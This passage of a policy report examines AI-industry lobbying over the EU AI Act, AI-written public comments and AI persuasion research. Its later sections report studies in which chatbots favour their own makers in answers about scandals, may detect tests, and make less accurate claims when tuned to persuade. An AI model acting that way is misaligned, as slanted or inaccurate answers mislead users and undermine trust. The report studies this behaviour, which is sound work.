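The negotiators reached that deal in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It exempts many freely downloadable models from the documentation duty. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies had tried to widen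 this exemption and raise the threshold.

France and Germany had wanted no binding duties for foundation models. The final Act included some, but fewer than Parliament had proposed. Parliament would have required a risk assessment for every foundation model, while the Act requires one only for the most powerful. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) concluded that Big Tech had largely succeeded in preventing requirements for foundation models, but it was published a month before negotiators agreed on binding ones.

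In February 2024, weeks after the member states approved the text, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. Critics suspected that Mistral had been speaking for American companies. The two companies' interests did overlap, but Mistral had enough reasons of its own to oppose obligations on models.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply, but the duties apply whether or not they sign. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that 13 independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

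The developers had better access to the drafters than other groups did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, based on interviews and lobbying papers, found that the developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations took part in larger meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

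Google nevertheless complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the developers. Both complaints could be accurate, because the other groups had more seats and the developers had more of the drafters' time. Some extra contact was reasonable, since developers know best how their models work. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) describes privileged access for a few leading American companies near the end of the process, which is harder to justify.

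The drafts changed as follows on three points:

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Developers of the most powerful models must assess it | On an optional list, with conditions | Not one of the four risks that they must always assess |
| Datasets obtained from others | Check them for copyright problems | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No separate measure |
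| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Adopt technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses |

Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof that they coordinated, though both could have copied a trade association. The third draft of the Code of Practice made the change. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in Germany's lobby register, had asked that checks on datasets be subject to "reasonable efforts", and the third draft used the same phrase. The phrase is common in legal writing, so the match is suggestive but not conclusive.

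The companies said the second draft went beyond the Act, and they were partly right about discrimination. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights only if the risk is specific to the most capable models, and a small program for sorting CVs can discriminate as badly as a large model. Campaigners objected that the third draft let developers decide which harms were foreseeable. They also argued that a bias in one large model can spread to thousands of products built on it.

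Birhane and colleagues write that the Code was diluted at each stage, but the final rule on infringing output, shown in the last row of the table, was stricter than the third draft's. The final Code also told developers to exclude known piracy websites from the data they collect. It kept a requirement for independent outside evaluation of the most powerful models, with some exceptions, although the unsigned paper had objected to mandatory outside assessments. California and New York had dropped outside audits from their laws.

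EU officials denied that industry pressure had watered down the Code, according to Dawn. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's association, welcomed the final version as simpler and closer to the Act's text, but still called it too bureaucratic. The legal arguments may have persuaded the drafters, or they may have feared that nobody would sign. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign".

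That fear gave the companies bargaining power without any election spending. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the Code, but Meta refused. Refusing to sign is a limited threat, though, because Meta still has to obey the Act and must find another way to show that it does.

### The Digital Omnibus

*EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) reports that on 3 July 2025 the heads of 46 companies calling themselves European "AI Champions" asked the Commission to "stop the clock". They wanted a two-year pause in the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk AI. The companies included Mistral and industrial firms such as Airbus. Meta's German subsidiary also asks for a pause, and for a longer enforcement timetable, in its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register (2026).

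The Commission refused that July, as IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Four months later it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that included a delay to the high-risk rules. Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the final terms, which entered into force on 27 July:

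| Subject | Original Act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after standards or guidance are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after standards or guidance are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
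| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff's knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it is sufficient | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, with no required level |
| Public register of systems that companies judge exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Abolished | Required, with less detail |
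| AI in machinery | Under the AI Act | Under the AI Act | Mostly under machinery law |
| AI for making fake nudes of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | No delay | No delay |

The companies that asked for a two-year delay got 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 months for products and no delay for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the concessions the Commission had proposed, keeping the register and a weaker duty to train staff.

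The final law's dates are more generous to companies than those the Commission proposed. Under the proposal, if standards had been ready on 1 January 2027, the rules on high-risk uses would have applied from July. The final law gives companies until December even if the standards are ready early. It also lets them plan around a fixed date.

The delay will permanently exempt some systems, because those already on sale when the rules begin only have to comply if their design changes significantly. For example, a company that starts selling a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk rules, while a competitor that launches a similar program in January 2028 has to comply at once. Many of these exemptions may not last long, because companies update most software often.

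### Late standards, competitiveness and Washington

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Without standards, each company would have had to work out what the Act's general requirements meant, which is hardest for small companies. That is a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but it doesn't explain why the Commission also wanted to abolish the register and relieve companies of the duty to train their staff, since neither depended on a standard.

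The companies also help write the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that civil society organisations made up only 9% of the responsible European committee's members. This gives industry a lot of influence over the content, but nobody has shown that companies slowed the work to get a delay.

Concern about competitiveness explains more of the package. European leaders feared that regulation was holding the economy back, and in early 2025 the Commission dropped a planned law to help consumers claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The Omnibus extends concessions for small companies to somewhat larger ones, which does little for Google or Meta. European manufacturers got one of the biggest permanent changes, the separate treatment of machinery. The last dispute in the negotiations was also about regulated products, and Mondaq's *Digital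 Omnibus on AI* reports that it delayed a deal expected in April 2026.

The US government had also been pressing the EU. Vice President Vance attacked European AI regulation in Paris in February 2025, and the same month Trump threatened tariffs in response to taxes and fines on American technology companies. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the Code. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, the Mission also used the letter to push for a pause in implementing the Act.

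This pressure makes Europe a weaker test of whether the companies' influence depends on American campaign finance. Several of them had donated to Trump's inauguration, and his government then argued for their interests abroad. It may have done so even without the donations, because the companies are some of America's most valuable exporters. But the EU published the Code despite the letter and has not postponed the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to American developers.

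Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of the large technology companies and their associations, and shows that the companies wanted much of what the Commission proposed. Many European manufacturers and governments also wanted a delay, so the comparison can't show how much the American companies influenced the proposals. The timing is better evidence of some outside pressure. The Commission refused a pause in July 2025, when the standards were already late, so their lateness alone can't explain why it proposed one in November.

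Opinions of the result differ. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. To call the Omnibus regulatory capture, we would have to show that applying the high-risk rules in 2026, without standards, would have served the public better. People whom hiring or credit software treats unfairly will have less protection for 16 months, but rules that companies couldn't interpret might not have protected them well either.

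The companies gained a lot in Europe without super PACs, relying on access, technical knowledge, the threat not to sign the Code and the support of national governments. They were less successful where the public was paying attention. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that make fake nudes, which was not in the Commission's proposal, after such tools had spread widely. xAI has been fighting a similar ban in Minnesota.

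The general-purpose model duties also survived, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break them. According to OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, the company now publishes summaries of its training content, citing the Act. The Omnibus even strengthened the Commission's AI Office by making it the sole supervisor of most products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. For these products, companies will deal with and lobby one regulator instead of 27.

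Companies will have plenty to lobby the Commission about, because by August 2027 it must decide which of the Act's duties manufacturers can skip when another product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. Few voters will follow that decision, and Culpepper's argument suggests that business does best when the public pays little attention.

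## Advocacy carried out with AI

Lobbying has always needed people to read drafts, write papers and attend meetings. Language models can now do some of this work for much less money. If following a bill through a legislature takes $1 million of staff time and AI cuts that to $100,000, a company can follow ten bills for the price of one. But its opponents save money too, and officials may stop paying attention to letters that cost nothing to write. Whether AI lets money buy more influence depends on the task:

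| Use of AI | Documented in practice | Shown only in experiments | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking bills and drafting amendments | Commercial tracking software; a Brazilian city ordinance written by ChatGPT | Judging which bills matter to which companies | Finding small, valuable changes that nobody else notices |
| Producing letters and comments in bulk | Campaigns on platforms that sell AI writing tools | Legislators replying to machine-written letters | AI agents swamping agencies on their own |
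| Persuading voters | Reports of campaigns using chatbots to text voters | Large shifts of opinion after a short chat | Deciding elections |
| Choosing which legislators to target | Predicting which members of the public will answer an appeal | Little so far | Predicting which legislators will give way, and to what |

### Bills, amendments and targets

John Nay ran an early test of AI as a lobbyist. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), he used an OpenAI model to classify whether particular bills in Congress were relevant to particular public companies. When the model classified a bill as relevant, it drafted a letter asking the bill's sponsor for changes. Its classifications were right about 75% of the time, but always answering "no" would have been right about 71% of the time because most of the bills were irrelevant. Nay did not test whether the letters would persuade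 anyone.

His result is now mainly of historical interest because today's models are far more capable. Firms such as FiscalNote and Quorum sell software that uses AI to track and summarise bills. ChatGPT has also drafted at least one law, an ordinance on stolen water meters that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed in 2023. The Associated Press reported that the ordinance's sponsor revealed ChatGPT's role after it passed.

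Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier worry more about changes too small to notice. In *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023), they expect lobbyists to use AI to look for "microlegislation", the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small pieces of law that serve narrow interests. The software would propose many tiny amendments, estimate each one's value to the client and suggest how to get it adopted.

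Suppose a bill requires audits of any developer with revenue above $50 million *or* AI spending above $1 billion. If a lobbyist gets "or" changed to "and", a company with $40 million in revenue and $5 billion in AI spending no longer needs an audit. A tired legislative aide could easily miss that. Lobbyists made such changes long before AI, and McKay found cases in the 2009 health care debate where senators turned lobbyists' comments directly into amendments. AI would make it easy to search through thousands of possible changes.

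The same search also helps watchdog groups. A group with two employees can ask a model to explain every change in a 500-page bill, work that Google could always pay lawyers to do but the group could not. The group needs the text first, though, and AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the Senate's AI bill before its sponsors had published a draft. A legislator also has to agree to introduce an amendment, so groups still need access to legislators, though AI makes that access more useful.

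AI could also help lobbyists choose which legislators to target. On a committee of 13 members, any competent lobbyist already knows who is undecided. But nobody can follow all of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, so software that predicted which of them might change their minds could save a national campaign a lot of money. Nobody has publicly shown that such predictions work well enough to change the outcome of a bill.

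### The campaign against Southern California's heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 it proposed two rules to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules would have charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 or $100, and required electric heat pumps to reach 90% of heater sales by 2036. The agency estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

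On 6 June 2025 the agency's board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing them, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

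Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and has not said who paid him. He is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. The gas company publicly opposed the rules and is an obvious possible source of the money, but nobody has shown that it funded the campaign.

Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described their methods in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections. CiviClick contacted more than 500,000 people from its database, so the 20,000 comments came from at most 4% of them. The agency amended the rules halfway through, and Klink ran a second round that produced three times as many messages as the first, which implies roughly 5,000 messages in the first round and 15,000 in the second. If many people wrote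 in both rounds, the comments came from far fewer than 20,000 people.

Some of those people may not have written. Agency staff noticed that several messages came from the same CiviClick email address under different names, and that one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing his own agency's rule. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and only five replied. Two said they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about it. A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people, who all denied writing.

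Five replies, three of them denials, are too few to show how common false comments were. Even if the five were a random selection, the true share could be anywhere from about 15%, which would still be 3,000 letters, to 95%. They were probably not random, since a person who discovers a letter in their name may be more likely to reply than one who remembers sending it. The agency said it could not reach a conclusion about the whole batch.

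It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of them. Clevinger told reporters that CiviClick did not use its AI tools in this campaign, but a Sierra Club adviser said he doubted that. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article, describes the tools. The platform asks a supporter a few questions, such as how a tax increase would affect her budget, and writes an email based on her answers. It also predicts how likely each person is to respond to an appeal.

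If Clevinger is telling the truth, a consultant with a large database obtained all this without AI. There is a precedent from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its internet rules. Investigators later found that about 18 million were fake. Companies hired to find supporters had impersonated millions of real people. Repeated sentences often exposed those campaigns, but AI removes that clue by wording every letter differently.

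Officials may not notice when AI has written a message to them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. People wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the other half. The researchers reasoned that legislators wouldn't bother to answer a machine, so they compared reply rates. The results suggested that legislators could not reliably tell the two kinds of email apart, even though GPT-3 is very weak by today's standards.

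### Did the comments decide the vote?

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said they made the "ultimate difference", but he was speaking in an advertisement for the company he had hired.

The board had other reasons to reject the rules. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. In the weeks before the vote, a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about the cost of new appliances. Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had spread misleading information about the rules. That might have led some people to sincerely oppose them.

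One changed vote would have produced a tie, so any of these might have mattered. We can't tell which from the result. We would need to know what the undecided members believed about the emails, and what they would have done if they had received 200 of them.

A smaller campaign followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering a one-year delay to a rule phasing out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for at least 85 letters on the subject, which were sent by a software company that uses AI. Some residents told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never written the letters sent in their names. The agency's staff recommended the delay that spring.

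Neither campaign concerned AI policy, but both show that an AI company could buy a similar one to defeat, for example, a local rule on data centres, and that this would be hard to prove afterwards.

### How persuasive the models are

A campaign can also try to change people's opinions instead of inventing or collecting them. The largest study of AI persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

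A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling it to provide facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.6 points, more than storytelling, moral appeals or any other strategy tested. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers used AI and professional fact-checkers to examine 466,769 claims that the models had made. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, since each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But a model that makes 25 claims in nine minutes has more chances to get something wrong than one that makes eight. A campaign that cared only about winning would have a reason to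 accept the errors.

The strongest follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, among them four world champions. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

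| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They then used more facts but still lost. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced an average of 294 words almost instantly. Its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster, not from any unusual psychological skill.

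In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. This result is harder to dismiss than a change on a 100-point scale, because participants had to give up money.

### From a paid chat to a vote

People in these studies talked about politics because researchers paid them, but most voters delete a campaign's messages. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 4% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot, which is the highest response rate the heater campaign could have achieved. If the chatbot changes the votes of 5% of those 40,000 people, and 40% of the changes last until election day, the campaign gains 800 voters. That would decide only a very close race. The 5% is an assumption and may be too high, because a voter can move ten points towards a candidate's housing policy and still vote for her usual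 party.

Kalla and Broockman's experiments suggest that campaign contact usually does little to change people's votes in a general election. Participants in the studies of chatbot persuasion heard only one side, whereas a voter in a contested race hears from both campaigns. If both have equally good chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out.

Like other campaigning, AI persuasion should work better in primaries and ballot measures, and it should also work better on technical policies about which few voters have firm opinions. An AI company might gain more by persuading 2,000 people in a committee chairman's district to call his office than by trying to change two million votes. This would resemble the heater campaign, except that the callers would believe what they said.

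### Can AI companies do this better than their opponents?

Most of these tools are for sale to anyone. OpenAI's critics can use OpenAI's models, and if the company stopped them, they could use a rival's model or download an open one. A developer has a special advantage only if it has something others can't buy.

A leading AI company has better models than other advocates because it uses systems internally before releasing them, but this probably matters little for persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. They also trained a reward model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose a small downloadable model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly equal to GPT-4o's in August 2024. An advocacy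 group with one good engineer could do the same.

An unreleased model might offer a bigger advantage in finding loopholes or planning a campaign, where ability could matter more than the number of facts per minute. No experiment has tested this, and the advantage would usually last only until a competitor released an equally capable model.

A developer's cheap computing matters even less. In the 2026 experiments, the model wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. If a million words cost $20, a million conversations would cost about $38,000. A developer that used its own model for free would save that amount, but the campaign's main expense would be finding a million people willing to talk. By comparison, Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million on Alex Bores alone.

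Developers also know a great deal about their users, but in the 2025 study, telling a model about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average, and never more than one point. A company could still use millions of conversations like a very large opinion poll, to learn which arguments about AI worry people and which reassure them. Using private conversations this way would be a scandal if it came out, and nobody has shown that any developer has done it.

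A developer's main advantage may be its audience. A campaign has to pay to start each conversation, whereas hundreds of millions of people open a chatbot every week and ask it questions, some of them about politics. If a model's answers about its maker or AI regulation slightly favoured the company, they would reach people who had not asked for advocacy and might not recognise it. Opponents can't buy this access, though they can publish material that the models may learn from.

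Popular AI products can also give their makers political influence, even if the products' answers are unbiased, because people may object to rules that would take the products away. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain advanced AI. One is AI companies' influence, which Barnett considers reversible. He thinks society's dependence on AI would make that influence worse and would itself be harder to undo.

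### Chatbots that go easy on their makers

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether chatbots already favour the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. They then asked 21 models, three from each company, 25 kinds of question about the stories, such as whether an article was accurate or what it implied about the company's chief executive. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was, without being told which model had written it.

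A simple average would mislead, because some models are kinder about everyone and some scandals are less serious than others. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a company's models score 0.55 on stories about their maker and 0.50 on stories about its rivals. If the rivals' models also score 0.02 higher on that company's stories, the stories themselves probably explain 0.02 of the gap. The remaining 0.03 is the models' partiality. Finke and Casper's statistical model makes this correction for all the companies at once, and also adjusts for the question and the grader:

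| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were as favorable as possible about their maker and as unfavorable as possible about everyone else. The graders scored answers from 1 to 5, so xAI's result equals about 0.6 points on that scale and OpenAI's about 0.15. A user would not notice a 0.15-point difference in a single conversation.

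The study doesn't show why this happens. A company might deliberately train its models to protect its reputation, or the models might learn to do so without anyone intending it, for example from documents written by the company's staff. Finke and Casper point out that Anthropic's published principles say its model Claude should avoid causing the company legal, political or reputational harm. That could encourage the bias, although the same document also says Claude should be even-handed on politics. There is more direct evidence from xAI that a company's staff can tilt answers. Its head of engineering acknowledged in 2025 that someone had changed Grok's instructions about handling sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

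At all four companies with a measurable bias, the newest model was the least biased. The companies may be fixing the problem, or newer models may be better at detecting tests. Two Claude models sometimes treated stories about events after their training as possible fabrications, which may have made Anthropic's score worse than it should be.

The experiment mostly asked about scandals, so its results are weak evidence about lobbying. It did not test whether the models favour the laws their makers want or whether their answers change anyone's mind. Meta and Google spend heavily on lobbying, but their models showed no bias, so a company's political ambitions don't predict the result. A better test would compare each model's answers about SB 53, preemption and export controls with its maker's positions. If models favour those positions, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should differ wherever the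 companies do.

### Checking who sent a comment

After the heater vote, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the AI astroturf campaign, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The legislature also passed SB 1159, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. The law forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they send about as many as a person ordinarily would.

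The ban might not have covered the campaign that inspired it. If CiviClick did not use AI, as Clevinger says, this clause would not apply to any false letters it sent, although other fraud laws might. A law against submitting comments in other people's names by any method would have avoided the problem.

The law also lets agencies check for AI with detection tools that large developers must provide. Those tools cover audio, images and video, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1159* (2026). Public comments, however, are mostly text. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. Even if such a system detected AI perfectly, it would reject a comment from a disabled resident who used AI to express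 her own opinion and accept a forged letter that a consultant had typed himself.

Agencies would do better to check each sender's identity when the comment arrives. At the South Coast agency, only 3% of the people contacted afterwards replied. At that rate, staff would have to contact around 13,000 people to get the roughly 385 replies needed to estimate the share of false comments to within five percentage points. Requiring each sender to click a link before the agency accepts the comment would cost almost nothing. This would stop a company from using the name of someone who knows nothing about the issue, though it would not stop a forger with thousands of email accounts.

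Stricter checks would catch more forgeries but also put off more real people. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* quotes a planner who suggests asking for little more than a postcode, because people worry about what happens to their personal data. Two civil liberties groups opposed SB 1159 partly because officials might have to question people about whether they had used AI. California's open-meetings law lets people comment without giving their real names, which protects a tenant criticising her landlord but also a company posing as a tenant.

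Identity checks also miss campaigns that use real people. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which an organiser sends AI-written messages to thousands of supporters, who post them under their own names. Each message has a different style, so the campaign looks spontaneous. The paper cites reporting that LogiVote, a platform for such campaigns, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

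This is less dishonest than forgery, because the supporters exist and may agree with every word. Unions and charities have handed out form letters for decades. But the public can't see that one organisation started and paid for the campaign. Kunst and colleagues propose treating the platforms as political action committees, which would require them to reveal their funders. In the United States, such a rule would fill a gap in the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which doesn't cover campaigns that urge the public to contact officials. It would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, since it would regulate how citizens organise to speak.

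Disclosure would have helped the South Coast board more than an AI detector. If Klink had had to name his client, the board members could have judged for themselves how well 20,000 emails reflected public opinion. Disclosure has limits, however. In the Bay Area case, lobbying records showed that Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council was campaigning against the heater rule, but the council would not say what the money was for.

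Officials can also make bulk comments less influential by disregarding how many there are. Federal agencies have to answer the arguments in the comments they receive, and 20,000 emails making the same argument need only one answer. AI can help staff group the emails and find the few that contain something new. Disregarding the number of comments is harder for a board like South Coast's, because many of its members hold elected office and will wonder whether the people writing to them will vote.
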